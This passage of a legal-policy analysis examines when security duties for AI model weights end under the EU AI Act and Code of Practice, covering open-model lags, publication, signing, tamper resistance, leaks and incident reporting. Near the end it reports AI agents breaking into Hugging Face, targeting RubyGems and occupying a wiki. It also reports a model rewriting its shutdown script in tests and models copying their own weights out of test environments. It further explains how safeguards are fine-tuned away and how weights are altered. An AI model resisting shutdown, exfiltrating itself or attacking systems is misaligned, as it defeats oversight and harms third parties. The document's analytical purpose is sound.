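Open models tend to trail the best closed ones by some months, and this lag is a rough guide to how long the commitment lasts for a model that leads when it goes on sale. Raschka measured each major open model's lag from the first closed model on public sale that had matched or beaten its score. On 3 December 2026 the open leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released, as the lag grew by a day each day. Other notable open models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo) behind at launch. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index.

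Open-weight models had a longer lag behind closed models in cyber offence. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry rated GLM-5.3 equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. By October, GLM-5.3 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, but not GPT-5.5, from April.

A closed model that took the lead on 1 January might therefore lose the commitment's protection in early April on the overall reading. On the every-risk reading, the protection would last until at least July if cyber offence was the last relevant skill in which an open model caught up. If the model was on sale for 18 months, it would be protected for a sixth of that time on the first reading and rather more than a third on the second. Protection may last slightly longer than the lags suggest, because Raschka's method finds a closed model that has matched or beaten the open one and so is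 not yet inferior to it. A model that was already behind its closed rivals at launch would be protected for less time, perhaps none.

These averages cannot show whether a particular model is exempt on a particular day. They describe past releases, and the next release depends on a few companies continuing to give away their best models. The cyber figure also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Moonshot says only that this model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so the cyber lag may have shrunk. Mantell and Stewart add that some scores on the cyber index are based on only a few tests.

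Downloadable models can catch up with closed ones sooner in cyber than overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, rates the model as comparable overall to a closed model from December 2025, and in cyber to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. UK AISI also estimated a four-month lag on short cyber tasks, but a lag of nearly seven months on long, multi-step attacks against simulated networks. It considers the longer estimate weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. UK AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 on one of them. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5.

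The choice of test matters just as much for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make open models look better than they are. A company that compared models only on public tests might claim the exemption months too early.

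These figures do not estimate the lag for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. On the every-risk reading, a company would have to run its own comparison for each of these risks. It can do so properly because it has its own weights and can download the rival's. Laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier in private, so an unreleased model is likely to be further ahead of downloadable models than the figures suggest and to need protection for longer.

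### Whether the Code can waive a duty in the Act

Article 55(1)(d) makes no exception for models weaker than a downloadable one. A voluntary code cannot amend a regulation, so its exemption can only be an opinion about what protection is adequate, and a company with an exempt model must still give it "adequate" protection.

The opinion behind the exemption is often reasonable. If stealing a model would add almost nothing to the risk because a better one is free to download, passwords, software updates and locked doors may be enough, and confidential computing is unnecessary. But the argument fails for some risks, such as tampering or the theft of a variant that is unusually good at hacking, and the Act may then require measures that the Code does not.

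The drafting history offers some support for this view. In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues stated that gaps in the Code do not absolve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final chapter omits this statement, and a company might argue that the drafters had come to see the Code as complete. But the chapter's other commitments still apply to an exempt model. A signatory must consider weak infrastructure security and vulnerability to theft as possible sources of risk, and may not proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. If it concludes that losing the weights would be dangerous, it must act, even though Commitment 6 no longer specifies the measures to take.

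The Commission is unlikely to fine a signatory that relies on the exemption in good faith. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and it would struggle to call a company negligent for following a text that it had itself assessed as adequate. It could still require better security from then on. A signatory that claims the exemption based on one favourable index would be in a weaker position.

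Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, cannot claim the exemption, because it is an exception to a commitment they never made. They can still use the reasoning behind it. The Commission's Guidelines suggest that a non-signatory compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. For a model weaker than a downloadable one, Meta could point out that the Code would not require special security from a signatory either. The AI Office would find it awkward to demand more from Meta than from a signatory with a similar model, but it could insist on seeing the comparison for each risk. Meta would also have to show how it handles the risks that the Code's other commitments address.

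### Leaving the systemic-risk class

A model could also stop being a systemic-risk model. This would have a much larger effect than the exemption, because all the duties in Article 55 would end, for signatories and everyone else. The exemption depends on the best open model, whereas systemic-risk status depends on the most advanced models of any kind. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. As those models improve, an old model should eventually stop qualifying, although the definition does not specify whether the comparison is with today's most advanced models or with those at the time of the model's release.

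The presumption based on computing does not adjust in this way. It continues to apply to a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, even if the model is weak by the standards of three years later. In July 2025, CSET still counted GPT-4, released in 2023, as a systemic-risk model, although several open models had overtaken it by then. A signatory with such a model could have claimed the exemption from Commitment 6, but it would still have had every other duty that applies to systemic-risk models.

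How a model can leave the Act's systemic-risk class depends on how it entered. A provider whose model meets the compute threshold can argue under Article 52(2), "with its notification", that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. At that point a leading company may not have finished training the model, and cannot argue that it is out of date.

Under Article 52(5), the provider of a model that the Commission designated individually can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons, and the arrival of much better models would be a natural one. A provider whose model entered the class through the compute threshold has no equivalent right. This difference is hard to justify, because the Commission examined the designated models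 before placing them in the class, while the others are there because of the amount of compute used to train them.

Such a provider can still send the Commission new arguments, since the Act does not forbid this, but the Commission has no deadline for answering. It can point to Article 52(6), which requires the Commission to keep its list of systemic-risk models up to date and so implies that models can come off it. It could also wait for an enforcement decision and argue in court that its model no longer meets the definition, but this is risky. The simplest solution is for the Commission to raise the threshold, as the Code's chairs urged, which would remove many old models from the systemic-risk class at once. Until then, a provider should assume that an ageing model stays in the class, even if its security can become lighter.

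## Whether the duty ends when weights are published

A company can also end a model's secrecy by publishing the weights for anyone to download. For a signatory of the Code, this ends the security commitment for those weights. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, Commitment 6 applies to a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download". This end point makes sense for theft, since anyone can get published weights without stealing them, but Article 55(1)(d) has no equivalent.

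### What the Act gives open models

The Act exempts providers of open models from some duties, but not if the model is a systemic-risk model. A provider that publishes any other model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information, need not write the usual technical documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The European Commission states in its Guidelines that an open-source licence is not sufficient to exempt the provider of a systemic-risk model.

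That passage concerns documentation and representatives, so it does not settle whether the security duty ends on publication, but it supports a broader argument. The legislators considered open release, decided what relief to give, and gave none from Article 55. They denied systemic-risk models even the relief on paperwork, so it would be odd if such a model lost the heavier security duty when its weights are published, without any provision to that effect.

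The Commission's view of the lifecycle also suggests that the duty does not end when weights are published. The Commission treats a model as the same model "throughout its development, market availability, and use", and people keep using open models for years.

Uploading weights to a public site is one of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. If the security duty started only at launch and ended at publication, a company whose first launch was an upload would take on the duty and lose it at the same moment. The Act would never have required the company to secure the weights, even during the months when they were secret. Anyone who argues that the duty starts at launch therefore has a reason to reject the view that it ends at publication, or else has to accept that open models fall outside the duty altogether.

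### What the provider still owes

Publishing the weights makes one file public. The provider must still assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents under Article 55, and the Code's commitments on these subjects continue after publication.

Monitoring becomes harder once the weights are published. The provider of a hosted model can watch for abuse in its logs, but it cannot see what others do with their own copies. Some of the methods listed in the Code work without logs, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums, or paying people who report flaws. Signatories must also check police and media reports for serious incidents, and tell companies that build on the model where to report them. An incident report should include the inputs that led to the harm, but only to the best of the provider's knowledge, which may be limited if the model ran on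 someone else's computer.

The company also has to keep protecting the versions it did not publish. The commitment's end point makes most sense if it applies to each version separately, because publishing one version does not publish the rest. Given the Code's broad definition of a model, it would be hard for the company to argue that the commitment has ended for every version because "the model's" parameters are now public.

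Publishing a model's base weights can even make an unpublished version easier to steal, because a thief then needs only the difference between the two. *BitDelta* (Liu et al., 2024) showed that one bit per weight is often enough to store the difference that fine-tuning makes. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples, that is 125 GB instead of 2 TB. Under a cap of 10 GB a day on outbound data, copying it would take less than two weeks instead of 200 days. A company that publishes a base model should therefore lower the cap on the machines that hold unpublished versions of it.

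The exemption for weaker models, however, lets a signatory that publishes its best version stop applying Commitment 6 to every inferior version, including early checkpoints, because a company's own published model counts as a downloadable one. This is mostly harmless, but versions that are better than the published one at something dangerous still matter, such as Moonshot's unreleased version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was trained with security data. A company that publishes this year's model and trains next year's from the same base also has to secure the new weights in full until it publishes them.

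### Borderline releases

When the Code's security duty ends depends on whether the public can download the weights, while the Act's exemptions for open models depend largely on the licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, illustrates the difference. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence from Meta, and the European Commission lists such thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence from being free and open-source. Yet the weights have been easy to obtain since 2024, so securing Meta's copies would no longer keep them secret.

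| Release | Free and open-source licence? | Does Commitment 6 end for that file? |
|---|---|---|
| Open download, any use | Yes | Yes |
| Open download, research use only | No | Yes |
| Download after an identity check that anyone can pass | Yes, if the other terms are open | Probably |
| Download for approved laboratories only | No | No |
| Access through a website or interface only | No | No |

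A research-only licence limits what people may lawfully do with the weights, but it does not control who has them, and criminals will ignore it.

Gated downloads are harder to classify. The Guidelines accept user verification as a reasonable safety measure in an open release, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The passage is about licences, but it is the closest official guide to what "publicly available" might mean. An identity check does little to keep the weights secret, because people who pass it can share the file, and an open-source licence gives them the right to. However, it gives the company a list of people to warn if something goes wrong.

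Suppose instead that a company lets only 200 approved laboratories download the weights. Because the public cannot download them, the weights remain unreleased, and all of Appendix 4 applies to the 200 copies on other people's machines. The company would have to enter each copy in its registry, control access to it and check the staff who can reach it, which is hardly possible with ordinary downloads. The weights would be almost as exposed as if the company had published them, yet it would keep every duty that applies to unreleased weights. It would do better to offer access through an interface or lend out sealed machines.

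Some companies publish weights but exclude the EU, as Meta did in 2025 when its Llama 4 licence withheld rights from people and companies based there. The Code's end point mentions no territory, so it presumably applies once the weights are public anywhere. In the Commission's view, a developer that clearly excludes the EU is not the provider there. A business that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider instead. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, that business has a security duty for weights that it did not train and that anyone can download.

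A company might also publish a compressed 4-bit copy and keep the 16-bit original. The original is technically unpublished, but light protection is probably adequate because it is only slightly better than the published copy.

### Whether adequate protection can mean none

A provider could accept that the duty continues after the weights are published but argue that it no longer requires anything, because adequate protection depends on the risk and a public file cannot be stolen or leaked. Commitment 6 supports this argument. It aims to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, all of which concern secrecy, and the Commission assessed the Code, including the end point, as adequate.

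This argument treats cybersecurity as secrecy alone. Security engineers normally also include integrity (nobody has altered the file) and availability (people can get it when they need it). The Act uses this wider sense elsewhere. Article 15, on high-risk AI systems, includes data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components among the attacks that cybersecurity should address. Recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" and cyberattacks as well as leakage and theft.

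The circumvention of safeguards gives only weak support for a cybersecurity duty after release. Someone who fine-tunes the refusals out of an open model is working on their own copy, and an open-source licence gives them the right to alter it, so it is hard to call this an attack on the provider's model. The Guidelines allow a licence to forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, but a licence term is not a security measure. The problem fits better under Article 55(1)(b), the duty to reduce systemic risks, which continues after release in any case.

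Availability adds little either, because so many people already hold copies of a popular open model. Integrity is the good argument for continuing the duty after publication, because a hospital that downloads an altered model is at risk whether or not the original was ever secret. The provider can also do a lot to prevent this at low cost.

So the better reading is that the duty continues after publication but covers less. The provider no longer has to keep the published file secret, but it should make sure that people can get a genuine copy, and it must still secure its physical infrastructure. DeepSeek, for example, publishes weights and also sells access to its models, so an intruder on its servers could swap the model that customers are using.

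When Commitment 6 ends, its measures against sabotage end too, and nothing in the Code replaces them. A signatory that in good faith does only what the Code requires is unlikely to face a fine, but it cannot assume that it has done all that the Act requires.

### Keeping copies genuine

Cryptographic signing lets a user check that a downloaded model is the one its developer published:

1. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a completely different fingerprint.
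2. It lists the fingerprints of all the files and signs the list with a private key that only it holds.
3. The user computes the fingerprints again from the downloaded files and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

The check fails if anyone has altered a file or the list. Checking 2 TB of weights at 2 GB a second takes about 17 minutes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025, so a provider does not have to invent its own method.

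A signature proves where a file came from, but not that the model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model, so the integrity of the released weights depends on security before release. Signatures also don't carry over to modified copies. Many people run compressed versions made by volunteers, which don't match the developer's fingerprints. The volunteers can sign their own files, but users then have to trust the volunteers. A provider can reduce the problem by publishing and signing the common compressed versions itself.

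File formats matter because some can contain code as well as numbers. Developers long shared models in pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when loaded. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on the sharing site Hugging Face. One gave an outsider control of the user's machine. A year later ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more that had got past the site's scanner. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but it cannot prevent someone from changing the numbers.

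Researchers at the French company Mithril Security demonstrated such a change in 2023. They edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it under a developer's name one letter away from the real one. On a benchmark of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Users could not have found the change with ordinary tests, but checking the model against the real developer's signature would have exposed it.

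An attacker can also replace the official files. In late 2023 Lasso Security found more than 1,500 working Hugging Face access tokens in public code. Some would have let an outsider change the files of well-known open models, including Meta's Llama 2. Attackers can also break into the host itself, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Under the Guidelines, a company that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider. It cannot run the host's security, but it can limit who is able to change its files, use tokens that expire soon, and have a program compare the public files with the signed list every hour. It should also publish its public key somewhere else, since an intruder who controls the download page could replace the key along with the model. The Commission expects providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. If someone replaced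 the official weights, that would very probably count as one, and under the Code the company would have five days to report it.

The AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on an open model to complain about cybersecurity, documentation and copyright, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the new enforcement powers. These companies also have to secure their own copies of the model. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies evaluating Chinese open models in October used secure infrastructure.

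### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Signing protects people who want the genuine model, but it doesn't stop others from removing the model's safeguards. The Code requires safeguards to resist fine-tuning, and Appendix 3.3 sets out tests that must be more thorough the more the provider relies on those safeguards. The standard ought to be high for an open release, because attackers can keep trying indefinitely and the provider cannot respond.

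In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning consistently undid existing safeguards within several hundred steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. These safeguards train a model to refuse, or to suppress what it knows, after it has learned dangerous material. The researchers instead tried to keep the model from learning it.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the pre-training data. A small language model trained on documents labelled by experts could then identify which of these were about dangerous biology and put the harmless ones back. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document.

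The team trained models on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and tested them on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but no worse on unrelated subjects. They withstood further training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards.

Those steps used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, and a determined group could use far more. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Combining the filter with another safeguard helped, but none of the defences stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering removes knowledge, so it is less obviously useful against manipulation or loss of control, which depend more on general skill and on how a model tends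 to behave.

Later tests have been mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied the idea to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data weakened the models on tasks involving viruses, and larger models tended to lose more. That trend is encouraging because the models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than systemic-risk models. The protein study calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but says that protecting open models is still an unsolved problem.

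*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* and reached a much less favourable result. The same behaviour can be written into a model's weights in different ways, some of which make further training slower. Changing only how the behaviour was written gave the unfiltered model, with little effort, the same apparent resistance as the strictly filtered one. Because the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous texts, slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge was missing. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for this effect. Filtered models still have the benefit of starting with less dangerous knowledge, but a provider should not treat the 10,000 steps as a guaranteed margin.

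Safeguards are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because each research group chooses its own attacks and metrics. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models. Until such tests are routine, a company that wants to publish a systemic-risk model can't safely rely on its safeguards surviving tampering, so it needs to show that the risk would be acceptable without them.

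### Recalling published weights

Measure 4.2 of the Code requires a signatory to withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks become unacceptable. The Commission can also demand a recall. This works for a hosted model because the company can switch off access within minutes. Withdrawing an open model means deleting the official download. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies.

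In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to run a toxicity test that the company required before release. Users had already saved the weights and soon posted them elsewhere.

A provider often does not know whom to warn. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The same is presumably true in Europe, since the models come from the same public sites.

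A recall can still do some good. The AI Office could have the provider delete the files, ask hosting sites to remove copies and publish a warning. If the provider had signed the model, it could also revoke the signature, and software that checks signatures would then not load the model. Law-abiding companies would mostly stop using it. A recall would help if the model had a hidden fault that harmed users, but it would do almost nothing if the model helped people build weapons, because those people would keep their copies.

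Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. The provider of a closed model can spread its assessment over years, testing again when someone finds a better way to use the model and restricting access if necessary. An open model needs a much wider margin because a single decision before release has to allow for every tool and training method that people will invent while the weights remain useful.

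The Code lists staged access as a partial remedy, with the weights held back at first. A company could sell access for six months, study how people misuse the model, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. During those six months it would have to secure the weights in full.

### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the best-known example of an assessment that assumes the safeguards will fail. Before releasing the model's weights, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. The modified version still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its own threshold for high risk in both biology and hacking. It was also only slightly better at biology than existing open models, so publishing it would add little to what was available.

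This method is sound, but its results depend on the testers' efforts, and later attackers will have better techniques. Comparing a model with existing open models can also miss gradual increases in capability. If ten successive releases each improve capability by 5%, each adds little, but together they raise it by 63%. A company therefore also needs a fixed limit that doesn't depend on what its competitors release.

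Few developers have followed the example. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only leading open model with known published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release, as of August 2026. The technical reports for most other leading open models did not cover tampering.

DeepSeek has since published a policy on the subject, dated 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assesses open release separately from its hosted service. When it tests a model it might publish, it leaves out the filters that run on its own servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails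 and in 12% with them.

The policy sorts models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
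| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Only with a documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

The L3 condition sets a fixed limit, which a comparison with other open models does not, and the tiers depend on each risk instead of an average score. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and does not promise to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee is drawn from the company's own departments, including product and operations, with outside experts only when necessary. The required tests also remove only the filters around the model, while an attacker would also retrain it, as OpenAI's researchers did.

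As a non-signatory, DeepSeek could offer this policy to the AI Office as part of its case for compliance. The policy's four risk areas are close to the Code's, and it would help to show that DeepSeek assesses risks before release, but a release policy is little evidence of security. Security will matter more as the policy takes effect. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the risk of publishing a model is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous capability. The first two options leave the company with weights it considers too dangerous to publish, which it then has to protect as carefully as any closed developer would.

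Signatories that publish some of their weights, such as Mistral AI, OpenAI and Google, can rely on the Code's end point for those weights. Non-signatories such as Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot would have to argue for an end point themselves. The AI Office can request information from all of them about how they keep their published weights genuine and their unpublished weights secret.

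## Weights that are leaked, stolen or copied

The European Commission's text of the Code requires signatories to protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This security commitment ends when a company deliberately releases the weights. It is unclear whether the commitment also ends when a thief or a careless employee makes them public, because the text does not specify who has to make them available.

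### Whether a leak ends the commitment

Read literally, the end point of Commitment 6 covers an upload by anyone. If a thief posted a model's weights on a file-sharing network, the company could immediately stop applying the commitment to that model. This is more reasonable than it may seem, because encrypting the company's own copy would not make the public copy secret, and the company would still have to answer for any security failures that led to the leak.

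The literal reading has a much larger effect through the exemption for weaker models, which uses nearly the same words. If a thief posted a closed model that was the most capable in every dangerous skill, every weaker model would be inferior to one that anyone can download. Signatories would then not have to apply Commitment 6, which contains the Code's measures against theft and sabotage, to any of those weaker models, and this could exempt most of the industry.

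The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a different part of the Code, on who in a company is responsible for risk, but its method of interpretation would help here. The method draws on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose and *effet utile*, the EU principle that courts should read a provision so that it works in practice.

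The surrounding text supports a narrower end point. Elsewhere, the Code uses almost the same phrase for a signatory's own actions, such as publishing the weights to give outside evaluators access, or holding back the download at first as a precaution. The other end point, secure deletion, is also something the signatory does itself.

The commitment's purpose also suggests that it continues after an unauthorised release. A commitment to prevent such releases would make little sense if one ended it. Recital 115 of the Act lists leakage among the hazards to consider, and the Code's recitals call purposive interpretation "particularly important".

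So the better reading is that only the company's own release ends the commitment. The company still doesn't have to guard a leaked file as if it were secret, because the Code calls for appropriate measures, and measures that serve no purpose aren't appropriate. Article 55(1)(d) has no end point, so under the Act a leak can only change what counts as adequate protection.

### What security can still achieve

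If one group has stolen the weights and kept them to itself, the public still cannot download them, so Commitment 6 continues to apply on either reading. The controls are still useful because, even if the first thief is a competitor saving on research, the next may be a terrorist group. The intruder may also still be in the network, waiting for a better version of the model. The company has to find and close the way in, and replace every key and password the intruder could have seen.

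The company also has to protect its product, because a thief can use the stolen copy to practise attacks on the model's refusals. Changing the filters around the product helps, and further training may make those attacks less reliable. The company can also find out what the stolen model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws before the thief exploits them. Appendix 4 does not list this measure, but it fits the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to reduce systemic risks.

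A sale among criminals is harder to classify. Files offered to a handful of buyers at a high price are not available to the public. If anyone with some cryptocurrency can buy them, the sale looks more like a download behind an identity check that anyone can pass. A limited sale tends to become an open one because every buyer can resell. If each holder sold one copy a month, a single copy would become 64 in six months and 4,096 in a year. Better security at the company can't slow the resale, but it can keep later versions away from the buyers while the stolen one goes out of date. Meanwhile, the company can warn likely victims and ask the police and hosting companies to take copies down.

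Once anyone can download the leaked weights for free, the company has much the same security work left as after a deliberate release, but helping people avoid altered copies is more awkward. The company could publish hashes of the real files so that people can check their copies, but this would also confirm to criminals that the leak was real. It will probably prefer to tell customers to use only the official service.

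It also needs a new risk assessment, because the old one may have relied on filters and account checks that a leaked copy lacks. A company that planned to keep the weights may also have tested the model against fine-tuning attacks much less than it would have for an open release.

### Leaks so far

The weights of LLaMA, Meta's first widely used family of language models, leaked about a week after Meta announced it on 24 February 2023. The models had between 7 and 65 billion weights each. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for copies, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that barred commercial use.

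On 3 March someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of the files from each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, which got some copies and download tools removed but could not stop the torrent. Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran compressed versions of the model on a laptop. Meta continued to give researchers access, and in July it published the next generation, Llama 2, for commercial use too.

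Article 55 would probably not have covered LLaMA even if the Act had applied then, because training the largest model took about 5.5×10^23 operations (6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion), about an eighteenth of the threshold. A company that distributed a systemic-risk model in the same way today would have to treat every researcher's copy as unreleased.

Mistral AI had a smaller leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a compressed model on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to identify where a file came from. Mensch did not demand its removal, and suggested on the download page that the user might consider crediting Mistral. He could be relaxed because the model was old and Mistral had built it on Llama 2. A company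 with 50 customers holding a systemic-risk model could not treat a leak so lightly, but it could put a different watermark in each customer's weights to help trace the source.

As far as is publicly known, nobody has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. In the best-known case of theft from a leading AI company, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres.

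### Whether a theft proves that security was inadequate

A successful theft does not by itself prove a breach of Article 55(1)(d), which requires only adequate protection. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar duty in data protection law this way in 2023, after hackers had published data from the Bulgarian tax authority. It held that the leak alone did not show that the authority's security was inappropriate, but that the authority had to prove its security was appropriate. A court could well treat stolen weights the same way.

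Whether a theft means that a signatory has failed its security commitments under the Code depends largely on who stole the weights. The Code requires protection against outside attackers who don't work for a state, which it defines as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals, spending several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure of their own but no prior access to the company. A company that loses its weights to such a group has missed its Security Goal. If the thief is a state agency with a hundred times the budget, it depends on whether the company's goal covered that agency or should have covered it.

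### Reporting a theft

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not list theft of weights, so it is unclear whether providers must report it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the definition for its many vague terms.

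The Code fills the gap for signatories by listing the exfiltration of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, whether a person or the model itself removes them. Unauthorised access to weights in secure storage also counts, even if the intruder copies nothing, as does unauthorised access to the model's "associated assets", which the drafters dropped from Commitment 6.

Suppose a signatory discovers on 1 March that someone has probably copied its weights. The procedure is:

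1. The clock starts on 1 March, because a suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" is enough.
2. The company sends an initial report by 6 March, within five days. It covers the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company can record what it does not know yet. If the incident has also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days.
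3. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks, so by 3 April and 1 May. They add the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring as these become available.
4. If the company resolves the incident on 15 May, the final report is due within 60 days, by 14 July.
5. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

"Resolved" means that the company has taken measures to reduce the systemic risk and to repair the harm "if possible". A company can therefore close the case after a public leak even though it can never recover the weights. It may also have to update its Model Report after a theft. If the weights contain personal data, data protection law may require a separate notification within 72 hours.

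The Code's reporting deadlines seem to apply when a human hacker steals a model's weights. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue otherwise, because the deadlines apply if "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, and the model does nothing when a person steals the file. But the definition of exfiltration expressly includes removal by an unauthorised actor, which would be pointless if only escapes by the model counted.

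The Commission has provided a reporting form but little guidance on these questions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a November 2025 template that follows the Code's list of information. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems mentions the reporting duty for general-purpose models but does not cover it.

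### The first test of the reporting rules

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone. On 20 July it had linked its agents to the attack, so under the Code its initial report was due by 25 July. One could argue for an earlier deadline, because two weeks before, OpenAI had found that someone had taken administrator-level control of its package store. If OpenAI had reason to suspect its own agents then, the takeover was arguably a serious breach in itself.

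Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require reports of future ones. Later events support this worry. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no report after independent researchers found that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online store of software packages. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Euractiv inferred that the company may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly.

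News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. Euractiv said it had not, while The Next Web, citing Reuters, said Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed a filing but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI's agents had occupied the wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, but nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not help with incidents the company fails to notice, and a thief who copies weights will try hard to avoid detection.

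Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that, according to lawyers, the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption. On that view, a company would not have to report that an unreleased model had copied its own weights out of a test environment. Recital 115 supports the opposite view, since it provides for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The AI Office does not seem to have accepted the lawyers' argument. Constantin cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

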